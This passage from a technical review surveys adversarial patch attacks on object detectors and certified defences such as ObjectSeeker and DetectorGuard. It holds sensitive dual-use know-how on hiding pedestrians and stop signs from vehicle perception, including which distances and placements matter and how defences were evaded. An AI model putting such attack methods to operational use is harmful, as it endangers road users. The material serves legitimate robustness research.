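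Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, therefore measured the longest unbroken time for which the detector missed a person. They taped an A4 print of a patch to the chest of a person who stood still and faced an approaching car. A phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second while the car covered the last 20 metres at about 7 km/h. When the sheet was blank, the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. The table compares their own patch, P³A, with three older ones. The last column shows each duration multiplied by the car's speed.

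| Patch | Longest miss, frames | Seconds | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues (2019) | 12 | 0.40 | 0.8 m |
| NAP | 5 | 0.17 | 0.3 m |
| T-SEA | 9 | 0.30 | 0.6 m |
| P³A | 69 | 2.30 | 4.5 m |

The new patch hid the person from YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4, for far longer than the older ones did, but the long miss began only when the car was about 4 metres away. Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they consider misses at longer distances unlikely to be dangerous. This is reasonable for a car at walking pace but not for a faster one. At 50 km/h, a car needs roughly 14 metres to brake on a dry road, even with no reaction delay, so a patch that works only within 4 metres would take effect too late to change whether the car can stop. Misses between 15 and 40 metres would matter more, and the duration of the longest miss does not show how often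 those occurred.

Cao and colleagues also criticise mAP as a measure of danger. A patch can break the box around a person into several fragments, or shrink it to the upper body. Each of these boxes may have an IoU below 0.5 and count as an error, but a car would still brake for it. Cao and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful only if the image contains at least one person whom no predicted box touches.

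The two measures can give very different results. In digital tests against Faster R-CNN, the detector's mAP was 82.5 with a random patch and 53.4 with T-SEA, a difference of 29 points. But the share of images with an entirely missed person was only slightly higher with T-SEA, at 26.0% compared with 23.1%. The missed-person measure can also understate the danger in crowds, because a person the detector has missed may not be counted if a neighbour's box touches them.

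### Patches beside the object

Huang, Kong and Lam (2019) fooled a detector with a signboard directly below an unaltered stop sign, so their attack was off-object but not distant.

Woo and Lee compared patches on a car with patches beside it. One design was a print of about 1.2 × 0.8 metres on the car's roof. Another surrounded the car on three sides with strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide. A third used strips on the left and right only. The detector was a version of YOLOv3 trained on aerial photographs, which scored 56.2 mAP without a patch.

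The camera results, which Woo and Lee credit to an earlier study, come from running the detector on video of a street filmed from about 40 metres up. The last two columns show how much of the original objectness score remained on average. The two camera values in each row come from separate tests with parked cars in sunlight.

| Placement | mAP, digital | Objectness left, digital | Objectness left, camera |
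|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 6.0 | 27% | 25% and 29% |
| Strips on three sides | 7.5 | 14% | 43% and 75% |
| Strips on two sides | 10.9 | 33% | Not tested |
| Random pattern, roof | 20.0 | 71% | Not tested |
| Random pattern, three sides | 27.3 | 79% | Not tested |

In the digital test, the three strips reduced objectness more than the roof patch did. On camera, the strips lost much of their effect while the roof patch kept its own, so the roof patch reduced objectness more. The comparison between the two tests is rough, because the digital figures average the loss for each car while the camera figures divide one average score by another.

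Woo and Lee attribute this to the position of the patch relative to the car. In a digital test, the strips are always exactly in their intended position. Outdoors, a change of viewpoint or an error in laying them out shifts them relative to the car, and an error of 10 cm is half the width of a strip. With the roof patch, which moves with the car, 29% and 34% of the objectness score remained when the cars were moving. If a few centimetres of misalignment weaken a patch beside a car, misalignment is probably a bigger problem for a patch across the street, though nobody has compared the two.

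Random strips had halved mAP in the digital tests, so some of the effect on camera may come from having any conspicuous object next to the car. The camera results include no random strips, so they can't separate this effect from that of the adversarial pattern.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusions about weather. Woo and Lee trained some patches on images with simulated rain, fog and snow, and conclude that this did not help. For the three strips, patches trained with weather reduced objectness by 79%, compared with 86% for those trained without it. But they also lowered mAP further, to 4.9 compared with 7.5. Weather training led to a lower mAP in every placement, whether or not the test images had simulated weather. Since mAP reflects final detections, training with weather made the patches slightly stronger by that measure.

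### A patch on the camera lens

Zolfi and colleagues placed their attack on the camera lens instead of in the scene. They printed eight blurred, coloured ovals on transparent film about 15 mm wide and stuck it to a webcam lens, aiming to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 without affecting the detection of other objects. Their loss function rewards lower confidence and accuracy for stop-sign boxes and penalises changes in the confidence of other categories.

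The patch was tested by recording a computer screen that played driving videos. The table shows the percentage of objects the detector missed because of each film.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed ovals | 42.3 | 21.5 |
| Random ovals | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

Random ovals hid a fifth of the stop signs, so about half of the 42.3% hidden by the computed pattern comes from having any coloured blobs in the picture. Compared with the random ovals, the computed pattern hid roughly 22 percentage points more of the stop signs but only 2 points more of the other objects. This is direct evidence that the attack is selective, and there is no such evidence for the blindness attack by Saha and colleagues. Zolfi and colleagues also saw that the detector often found the sign eventually, but so late that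 a car would have little time to respond.

They compare the 42.3%, a share of missed objects, with a digital result of 42.5, a drop in average precision from 95.2 to 52.7. Because these are different measures, their similarity is little evidence that nothing was lost in printing. The screen also removed many difficulties of a real street, such as glare and changing daylight.

Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film kept the driver-assistance system from detecting a stop sign, and a cyan film made it interpret a red traffic light as green. The demonstration shows that tinting the camera can make a commercial system fail, but it is not evidence about computed patterns.

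A lens attack changes the stop sign's pixels, although, as with a distant patch, nobody touches the sign. If an oval on the film has an opacity of 0.4 and a brightness of 50, a sign pixel behind it with a brightness of 200 becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50, or 140. The film can therefore alter the sign's own appearance, as the whole-image perturbations of Xie and colleagues do. It also stays in the same place in every frame and requires access to the camera, whereas a poster requires neither that access nor contact with the target.

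### A patch away from the objects

Of these thirteen studies, nine put the adversarial pattern only on the target, two put it directly beside the target, and one put it on the lens. Only Lee and Kolter placed a patch away from the objects it was meant to hide. The three trials published in 2025 and 2026 all used patches on the target or directly beside it.

Lee and Kolter printed the patch from their digital tests on ordinary paper and held it in view of a standard webcam in natural light while YOLOv3 ran on the live video. The detector stopped reporting objects that the patch did not touch. To their knowledge, this was the first physical patch to suppress detections without overlapping the targets.

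The patch had less influence on objects farther from it. When it stood at the side of the picture, Lee and Kolter had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it failed against objects that the detector recognised with enough confidence. The patch also suppressed detections of moving objects, as long as the patch itself stayed still.

Confident detections can survive because suppressing them takes a larger change in the detector's raw score. If a single sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve that turns a raw score into a value between 0 and 1) produces the confidence, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 takes a shift of 0.4 in the raw score, while lowering it from 0.95 to 0.5 takes 2.9. A weak influence from across the picture can therefore hide doubtful objects but leave clear ones in place, which in traffic usually include nearby, unobstructed pedestrians.

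Lee and Kolter present the trial in pictures and a video. They do not report the share of missed frames, the distances, or a comparison with an ordinary printed picture, which a detector might also react to. The trial is good evidence that a printed patch can suppress some detections it does not overlap, but it cannot show how often this happens. It also falls well short of supporting their suggestion that a sign on the sidewalk could hide all objects from an autonomous car.

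A patch must also be much larger on a street than on a desk to fill the same share of the picture. In the digital tests with valid colours, the patch filled between 19% and 29% of the picture's width. An upright A4 sheet fills that much of a 60-degree view at 60 to 95 cm from the camera. At 20 metres, it would take a billboard between 4.4 and 6.7 metres wide.

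## Repeat tests on other and newer detectors

Most evidence on off-object patches comes from tests on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which were published between 2015 and 2018. Later studies have varied the attack on YOLOv3 or tested newer detectors, but the broadest comparisons put the patch on the object.

### Moving the patch by one pixel

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, trained universal patches against YOLOv3 on COCO images of 416 × 416 pixels. The attack was white-box and lowered the objectness of all boxes, so as to make every object in the image disappear. Because the patch could land on an object, they compared each attacked image with the same image carrying a white square in the same place:

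$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n_i^{\text{patch}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of objects that the detector reports in image $i$ with a confidence of at least 0.5. If it reports eight objects with the white square in the image and two with the patch, the image scores 0.75.

An image in which the patch adds boxes gets a score of 0 rather than a negative score, which inflates low success rates. Suppose every image has four objects, and a harmless pattern removes one box in half of the images and adds one in the other half. The success rate would be 12.5%, although the average number of boxes hasn't changed.

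The patch's position during training mattered most. A patch trained at the centre of the image succeeded 95% of the time there, but only about 18% of the time after a shift of as little as one pixel. The table gives the average success rates for different ways of placing the patch during training.

| Position during training | Same position for the whole batch | New position for each image |
|---|---|---|
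| Fixed at the centre | 18.2% | Not applicable |
| Window that grows from the centre | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random from the start | 72.1% | 73.5% |

Shifting a patch by one pixel probably matters so much because YOLOv3 reduces the resolution in several steps, which changes how the patch lines up with the later filters. Saha and colleagues trained and tested their universal patches at the same spot in the corner, so their 20-point loss may depend on equally exact placement.

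Mirsky had found that a growing window helped greatly in training patches against segmentation networks. Against YOLOv3, it was no better than random placement. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.75 percentage points, so the small gain from choosing a new position for each image may be due to chance.

Starting the patch as black, white, grey or noise made no clear difference. Larger patches worked better, although Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested size on only eight images. Patches narrower than 60 pixels never exceeded a 50% success rate, while those 100 pixels wide exceeded 90%. Saha and colleagues had also needed about 100 pixels for a strong effect on YOLOv2. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues randomly varied the patch's colour, size and rotation to prepare it for printing, the best average success rate was 56.1%.

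### How far a patch reaches in YOLOv3

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured how a patch's influence declines with distance, which Lee and Kolter had only described. They made a patch with Lee and Kolter's method, pasted it at many positions in an image of an indoor scene, and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch stopped working when its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. That is just under a third of the image's width at their main camera's full resolution, which is 1,280 pixels wide.

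The result covers one object in one scene, and Schack and colleagues note that the radius depends on patch size, resolution and the object. It is still evidence that a patch's effectiveness depends on its position in the picture. They describe each patch as specific to the detector it was made for.

### A trigger beside a stop sign

YOLOv5 is the newest YOLO version with a clear off-object result. In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed a universal patch that sits just outside a stop sign's bounding box. They claim to be the first to attack detectors this way, but Huang, Kong and Lam used a signboard below a stop sign in 2019. In both attacks, the perturbation is off the object but close to it.

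An unaltered sign still produces its usual features, which an outside patch has to overcome. Lin and colleagues therefore lowered the highest stop-sign confidence in the image and added a second loss:

$$L_{FG} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert f_z(x_{\text{patch}}) - f_z(x_{\text{grey}})\rVert_2\right]$$

Here $f_z$ gives the features just before the detector's final layers, $x_{\text{patch}}$ is the image with the patch, and $x_{\text{grey}}$ is the image with the sign covered by a grey rectangle. Lowering this loss brings the patched image's features closer to those of an image in which the sign is hidden.

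They trained on 600 COCO images and tested on 500 others. The table shows the percentage of test images in which each detector missed the sign when the attack had white-box access to that detector.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kolter's method | 24.0 | 6.7 |
| Lee and Kolter's method with the stop-sign loss | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| PGD with the stop-sign loss | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Full method, best of six settings | 66.6 | 58.6 |

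Off-object attacks therefore work on YOLOv5 too, at least from right beside the target. The comparison doesn't include unaltered images or a plain square, so the pattern may not have caused some of the misses. In CARLA, where YOLOv3 always found the unaltered sign, the full method hid it for 58.9% of a nine-second approach, compared with 36.7% for ordinary PGD.

### How attention connects distant regions

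An attention layer can carry information from a distant patch to an object in one step, while a convolutional network needs many layers to do so. DETR, an early transformer detector, first uses a convolutional network to produce a feature map. Each cell of the map becomes a token, a list of numbers that describes one part of the image. The attention layers then combine information from different tokens.

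Every token $j$ produces a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, each of them another list of numbers. The weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$ depends on how well $j$'s query matches $i$'s key:

$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_j \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The layer's output for token $j$ is the sum of all values, weighted by $a_{ji}$. Distance does not appear in the formula.

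Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight that a patch gains is taken from the rest of the image. Suppose the query from an object's token matches the keys of all 625 tokens in an image equally well, so that each receives 0.16% of the weight. If a patch raises the match with its own key by 10, it receives 97%, and the output for the object's token comes almost entirely from the patch.

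Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one key can attract nearly every query at once. In trained transformers, queries tend to lie close together and keys form a separate cluster, so moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for most of them.

Ordinary attacks largely miss this weakness. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes in the match barely alter it, so its gradient nearly vanishes. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in most of the layers they examined, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack therefore raises the match itself, before the formula turns it into a weight. For a patch at token $i^*$ and $n$ queries, the basic loss to maximise is

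$$L_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j \cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

### A small patch in the corner of DETR's image

Lovisotto and colleagues tested four versions of DETR on 100 COCO images, resized to 800 pixels on the shorter side. They computed a separate patch for each image, using 1,000 steps of PGD with white-box access, and placed it near the top-left corner. The usual loss pushed the detector to label everything as background. The attention loss targeted only the first attention layer.

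The table shows mAP. The versions marked DC5 use a feature map with twice the resolution. A 64 × 64 pixel patch covers less than 0.64% of the image, about a ninth of the share that the full-size patch covered in the YOLOv2 tests.

| Feature network | No patch | 64 px, usual loss | 64 px, attention loss only | 64 px, both losses | 48 px, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 | 34.88 |
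| ResNet-50, DC5 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 15.03 | 7.34 | 18.94 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 9.80 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 10.18 | 4.19 | 17.05 |

A patch made with the attention loss alone removed almost all detections from the ResNet-101 version, even though that loss contains no term for any object or label. This is strong evidence that the patch works by drawing attention away from the objects. Covering part of the corner cannot explain the drop, because patches of the same size in the same place had very different effects depending on the loss.

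The scoring excluded predicted boxes and real objects with more than half of their area under the patch. The loss in mAP therefore comes mainly from objects that the patch left largely uncovered, and false boxes on the patch cannot explain it. But each patch was made for one image and one exact position, and on YOLOv3 such a patch failed when shifted by one pixel. The results show how vulnerable DETR is to an attacker who controls the digital image, but they provide little evidence of how vulnerable it is to a printed poster.

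Newer transformers may behave differently. In deformable transformers, each token attends to only a few positions, which the network selects. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam and Alouani, 2023) reports that attacks on ordinary attention do not transfer to this design. The paper develops attacks that redirect the selected positions instead. In one version, one patch steers attention to a second patch, whose pattern causes the error.

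### White-box tests of on-object patches

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison, in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They trained 280 patches, ten on each of 28 detectors, and tested every patch on all 28. The detectors included YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, a transformer detector built for speed. Each patch covered the centre of a person, and its width was 0.75 times the shorter side of the person's box.

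For YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, patches trained on most other groups of detectors did more damage than patches trained on the target itself. An attacker with white-box access should do at least as well as one without it, so this suggests that the optimisation worked poorly on those two designs. A weak white-box result therefore does not show that they are robust. For RT-DETR, the small gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues found in attention layers may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested this.

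The tests used plain grey squares as a control. All 28 detectors were sensitive to medium grey, possibly because training often uses that shade to fill empty parts of an image. Random noise had a negligible effect on one of the two test sets but a much larger effect on the other, COCO.

### Transfer of pedestrian patches

In the transfer tests by Bayer and colleagues, patches trained on large networks usually worked better on other detectors than patches trained on small ones. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks produced the patches that transferred best and were also the most resistant to patches from other groups. Patches trained on RT-DETR transferred poorly.

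Cao and colleagues trained their P³A patch on YOLOv2 and placed it on people in eight other datasets. The table compares P³A with a random patch. A person counts as missed only if no predicted box touches them. Only the first row is a white-box test.

| Detector tested | Images with a missed person, random patch | Images with a missed person, P³A | mAP, random patch | mAP, P³A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
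| YOLOv2 | 16.4% | 71.3% | 81.7 | 12.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 50.2% | 87.6 | 16.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 31.2% | 86.8 | 55.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.2 | 56.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 47.5% | 82.5 | 27.0 |
| SSD | 18.2% | 49.5% | 84.0 | 35.6 |

The patch did more damage to Faster R-CNN and SSD than to YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, so detector family is a poor predictor of transfer here. *DePatch* (2024), however, reports that its patches transfer very well within the YOLO and R-CNN families, and suggests that transfer between the families may require a different loss or training on several detectors at once. But when Cao and colleagues tested a DePatch patch trained on YOLOv2, the mAP was 79.4 for YOLOv4 and 67.1 for Faster R-CNN.

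*AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, gives the clearest figures for transfer in both directions. Patches trained on YOLO networks succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 4% to 30% of cases and against a deformable version of DETR, a transformer, in 16% to 62%. Patches trained on the deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO networks in about 74% of cases. Bayer and colleagues, however, had found that patches trained on RT-DETR were among the worst at transferring. Yan and colleagues report strong transfer between YOLO networks and Faster R-CNN in both directions.

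These studies use different attacks, datasets and scores, so together they cannot show which detectors share weaknesses. They do show that a patch trained on one detector can work against a very different one, and that the size of the effect is hard to predict from the detectors' designs.

### Searching for a position without the gradients

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, describe PatchBandit, an attack that chooses the patch's position itself and uses only the detector's output. It picks a place on a grid, tries random variations of the patch there, and adjusts the pixel values towards the variations that most lowered the detector's confidence in the object. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

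The method chooses places by learning from earlier attempts and from cues such as local texture, distance to an object, and overlap with one. An attack succeeds if it lowers the confidence of the image's top category by at least 0.25 and brings it to 0.10 or less. YOLOS in the table is a transformer detector.

| Detector | Success with cues | Success without cues | Median queries with cues | Median queries without cues |
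|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 1,079 | 1,013 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 177 | 353 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 61.3% | 290 | 283 |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that placement plays a key role in efficiency. In their results, the cues halved the number of queries for Faster R-CNN but made little difference for the other two detectors, and did not noticeably raise the success rate for any of the three. The query counts are uncertain, because another table gives medians of 49 for YOLOv5 and 8 for Faster R-CNN with the same method.

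The cues favour positions on or near objects, and the results group patches that overlap the target with those that don't. This search therefore doesn't show whether an attacker without gradients could find a distant position that works.

### Missing off-object tests on current detectors

The newest detectors with clear off-object results, YOLOv5 and DETR, both date from 2020. No clear off-object test of RT-DETR, or of YOLOv8 or later versions, was found. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) comes close. It tests patches made for YOLOv3 with the DPatch method on other detectors, including YOLOv11, and reports varied results for a stop sign. A DPatch patch does not need to touch its target, but this test is evidence about distance only if the patch stays clear of the sign.

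The on-object results cannot fill this gap, because a worn patch changes the wearer's own pixels and does not need to affect detection from elsewhere in the image.

Detectors that accept text queries, and so look for whatever object a user describes, are also an unknown. Bayer and colleagues tested 28 detectors and Cao and colleagues chose 11, but neither set includes one of this kind.

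## Defences and guarantees against patches

The evidence for a defence can be a test or a proof. In a test, researchers run a few attacks and measure what the detector still finds, but a better attack may later defeat the defence, especially if its designer knows how the defence works. A proof covers every patch within stated limits, though only for some of the objects. Proofs are particularly useful for distant patches, because the tests rarely kept the patch away from the objects. All the defences below date from 2020 to 2022, and newer ones may do better.

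### Training a detector on patched images

Saha and colleagues had considered adversarial training too slow for patches. In 2021, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, sped it up with a second network, a generator that turns random numbers and a category into a finished patch in one run. The generator and the detector train in alternation. The generator learns to make patches that look like objects to the detector, and the detector learns to give the true answer with and without them:

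$$L_D = L(x, y) + L\left(A(G(z,c), x),\ y\right)$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its true objects, and $A$ pastes the generator's patch $G(z,c)$ for category $c$ into it. The patches cover 5% to 25% of the image and can appear anywhere. Gittings and colleagues call this the first training-time defence for detectors, although Saha and colleagues had already retrained YOLOv2 to rely less on context.

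The table shows mAP on COCO. The "old" patches target the network as it was before the defence, and the "new" ones target the defended network.

| Detector | Undefended, old patches | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches | Defended, noise patches | Defended, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.86 | 33.06 | 5.63 | 36.39 | 41.38 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 30.94 | 4.43 | 33.93 | 40.77 |
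| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.36 | 40.55 | 14.89 | 40.38 | 45.54 |

The training lowered mAP on ordinary images by less than one point, and afterwards the old patches did little more harm than random noise. An attacker with access to the defended network could undo nearly all of this protection for two of the three detectors. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator did not produce enough different patches to learn from. A second type of patch, with a more natural texture, reduced the mAP of the defended ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN to 9.71 even though it targeted the undefended network, so an attacker may succeed without knowing about the defence.

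These results are weak evidence about distant patches. Gittings and colleagues tested attacks meant to create a false object at the patch, so a lower mAP does not show that the detector missed anything else. They did not test patches meant to hide distant objects.

### Masking the patch before detection

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, leave the detector alone and put another network in front of it. This mask network gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the detector receives the image multiplied by those values. If the mask network sets a patch to zero, the detector never sees the patch's pattern. Training looks for mask weights $\xi$ that keep the detector's loss low even for the worst patch $p$:

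$$\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p}\ L\left(f\left(x' \odot g(x';\xi)\right),\ y\right)\right]$$

where $x'$ is the photograph with the patch, $g$ the mask network and $f$ the detector.

The attack used to train and test the defence had access to both networks. On COCO, it placed one patch of 80 × 80 pixels at a random position to make YOLOv3 miss objects. The table gives the detector's mAP without a defence and with each of four defences.

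| Defence | No patch | Noise patch | Attack with 10 steps | Attack with 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 48.1 | 34.7 | 26.1 |
| Limited use of context | 34.9 | 31.2 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Removal of regions with sharp pixel changes | 48.9 | 45.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 49.4 | 45.4 | 41.9 |
| Pixel masking | 52.0 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

With pixel masking, the adversarial patch did only 1.7 points more damage than random noise. Limiting context, which Saha and colleagues proposed, performed worst. It lost 17 points even without a patch, compared with less than one point in their tests on YOLOv2.

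A defence can look strong because nobody has yet tried the right kind of patch. For example, removing regions with sharp changes between neighbouring pixels looks nearly as good as masking, but Chiang and colleagues found an easy way round it with smoother patches. These were weaker against the undefended detector, which scored 35.6 instead of 26.1, but stronger against the defended one, which scored 39.5 instead of 44.2.

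Thirty steps is a short attack compared with the 1,000 that Lovisotto and colleagues used. On INRIA, a collection of photographs of people, Chiang and colleagues used up to 300 steps with a patch on every person, and a version of their defence still scored 84.4, slightly above its score without patches. This is encouraging, but a gradient-based attack may stop improving once the mask sets a patch to zero, because small changes to the patch then no longer affect the detector. An attack that first searches for patterns the mask network fails to mask might do better.

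The INRIA test also shows how adversarial training can go wrong. The adversarially trained detector scored 88.9 on ordinary images but 95.4 when every person carried a patch of random noise. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person. If so, it might report a person where there is only a poster on a wall.

Masking should work well against distant patches, since masking a patch on a wall does not hide any part of a pedestrian. Chiang and colleagues did not test distant patches separately. Their patches on INRIA covered the people, and the random patches on COCO could land on an object or beside it. The mask network also sometimes left part of the patch visible, covered people near the edge of the picture, or caused a false detection.

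### Checking whether detections fit together

Context can also serve as a defence. In 2020, Li and colleagues (not the group that perturbed background patches) proposed a check that learns which objects usually appear together and flags detections that do not fit their surroundings. If an attack makes a detector label a stop sign as a cake, the check can flag the detection because cakes rarely appear near cars and traffic lights.

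Cai and colleagues replied in 2022 with attacks that choose several false labels together. An attack that makes a detector label an object in a street as a cake might also make it label the nearby objects as a table and chairs, so that the labels describe a believable room. These attacks can get past a defence that only checks whether the labels belong together.

The check also struggles to detect missing objects. A street without pedestrians is an ordinary scene, so if a patch makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the remaining labels look normal. A check that also examines the proposals the detector rejected might detect the missing object, but if it uses the same features as the detector, a distant patch could disturb the evidence it relies on.

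### ObjectSeeker step by step

A proof has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, manage this by hiding the patch from the detector without knowing where it is. The method has three steps:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts. Black out each part in turn, which gives 120 masked copies.
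2. Run an ordinary detector on the original image and on all the copies.
3. Merge the results. Discard a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same category from the original image. Group the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, combine each group into one box, and add these boxes to those from the original image.

Without an attack, the detector usually finds an object in the original image, so the merging step discards the duplicate boxes from the masked copies. If a patch hides the object in the original image, those boxes remain and the object stays in the output.

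The proof rests on the copies in which the blacked-out part covers the whole patch. Such a copy is the same whatever the patch contains, so the attacker cannot change the boxes that the detector finds there. The attacker can still try to get a good box discarded by creating another box in the original image. But that box would have to cover more than 60% of the good one, so it would usually overlap the object too. If $G$ is the true box of the object, $B$ the good box and $\tau$ the threshold of 0.6, some box in the final output covers at least this share of the object:

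$$\frac{\tau\,|B| - |B \setminus G|}{|G|}$$

Here $|B|$ is the area of $B$, and $|B \setminus G|$ is the area of the part of $B$ that lies outside the object. Combining boxes can only increase the share of the object that they cover. The procedure certifies an object if, for every permitted position of the patch, at least one copy covers the patch and yields a box for which this value is above zero. The value is above zero when more than 40% of the good box lies on the object.

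### An example on a grid

Suppose an image has six rows and six columns, and lines after the second and fourth rows and columns give eight masked copies. A pedestrian fills the eight cells in rows 2 to 5 of columns 5 and 6, and the patch fills one cell. Suppose also that the detector finds the pedestrian whenever at least half of the pedestrian's cells are visible, and draws its box around the visible part.

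| Position of the patch | Best part to black out | Pedestrian cells still visible | Detector finds the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns 1 to 4, any row | Columns 1 to 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Columns 5 and 6, row 1 or 2 | Rows 1 and 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Columns 5 and 6, row 3 or 4 | Rows 1 to 4 | 2 | No |
| Columns 5 and 6, row 5 or 6 | Rows 5 and 6 | 6 | Yes |

The procedure certifies this pedestrian against every patch that does not touch them. It does not certify them against patches over their body, because a patch in row 3 or 4 defeats all eight copies. Six cells are visible, so an attacker needs a box that covers more than 3.6 of them to get the good box discarded. The output therefore still contains a box over at least 45% of the pedestrian.

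The example also shows why distant patches are the easiest to certify against. If a line runs between the patch and the pedestrian, the defence can remove the patch and leave the pedestrian whole. No line separates the pedestrian from a patch directly above them in row 1, so removing that patch also removes the pedestrian's top row. If the detector needed seven visible cells instead of four, the certificate would fail for patches just above or below the pedestrian but hold for all those in columns 1 to 4.

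The detector still has to recognise the object without the blacked-out surroundings. This should be harder for objects whose detection depends heavily on context, such as the snowboards and toothbrushes in Nemes and Jordan's masking test.

### How many objects ObjectSeeker certifies

The table gives the certified recall, the percentage of all objects in the test images that the procedure certifies, for one square patch covering 1% of the image. A patch counts as over the object if any of it lies inside the bounding box, as far if it is more than 10% of the image's width or height away from the object, and as close otherwise. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, and Swin is a version of Mask R-CNN built on a vision transformer.

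| Dataset and detector | AP, undefended | AP, ObjectSeeker | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |

For 58.9% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, no single far patch of this size can hide the object from YOLOR with this defence, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The other 41.1% include objects that the detector misses without any attack, because Xiang and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that it finds 80% of objects in ordinary images (60% on COCO). The proof does not establish whether a patch could hide the rest.

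On KITTI, the certified recall for far patches is higher than the detector's ordinary recall of 80%, but it has a looser overlap requirement. The certificate accepts any box of the right category that overlaps the object at all, whereas ordinary recall requires an IoU above 0.5.

Certified recall for far and close patches barely changed when the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, a range that includes the corner patch Saha and colleagues used against YOLOv2. For patches over the object, it fell as the patch grew. Almost half of the objects in COCO are smaller than 1% of the image, which limits certified recall because a patch can cover these objects completely, and no defence can then detect them.

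The proof does not depend on the detector's design, so it also holds for transformers. A patch covered by a mask cannot affect a transformer's attention.

The defence's main drawback is that it is slow, because it has to run the detector 121 times on each image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second with 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors, and the certified recall was still 58.4%. They suggest applying the defence to only some frames of a video, which would leave the other frames without a guarantee.

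### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), the first defence with a proof against hiding patches, was much faster but certified fewer objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where there are objects of any kind. If the second network finds a cluster of object-like positions that none of the detector's boxes covers, the system raises an alert.

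The second network is hard to fool because its receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide. If $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field and $s$ the distance between neighbouring features, a patch can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With a patch of 32 pixels and features about 8 pixels apart, this is 8, so the patch reaches at most 64 of the 2,304 features in the map. The network also sets all negative evidence to zero, which means that the worst an attacker can do is erase the positive evidence in those 64 features. The proof erases it for every position of the patch and checks whether enough evidence for the object remains.

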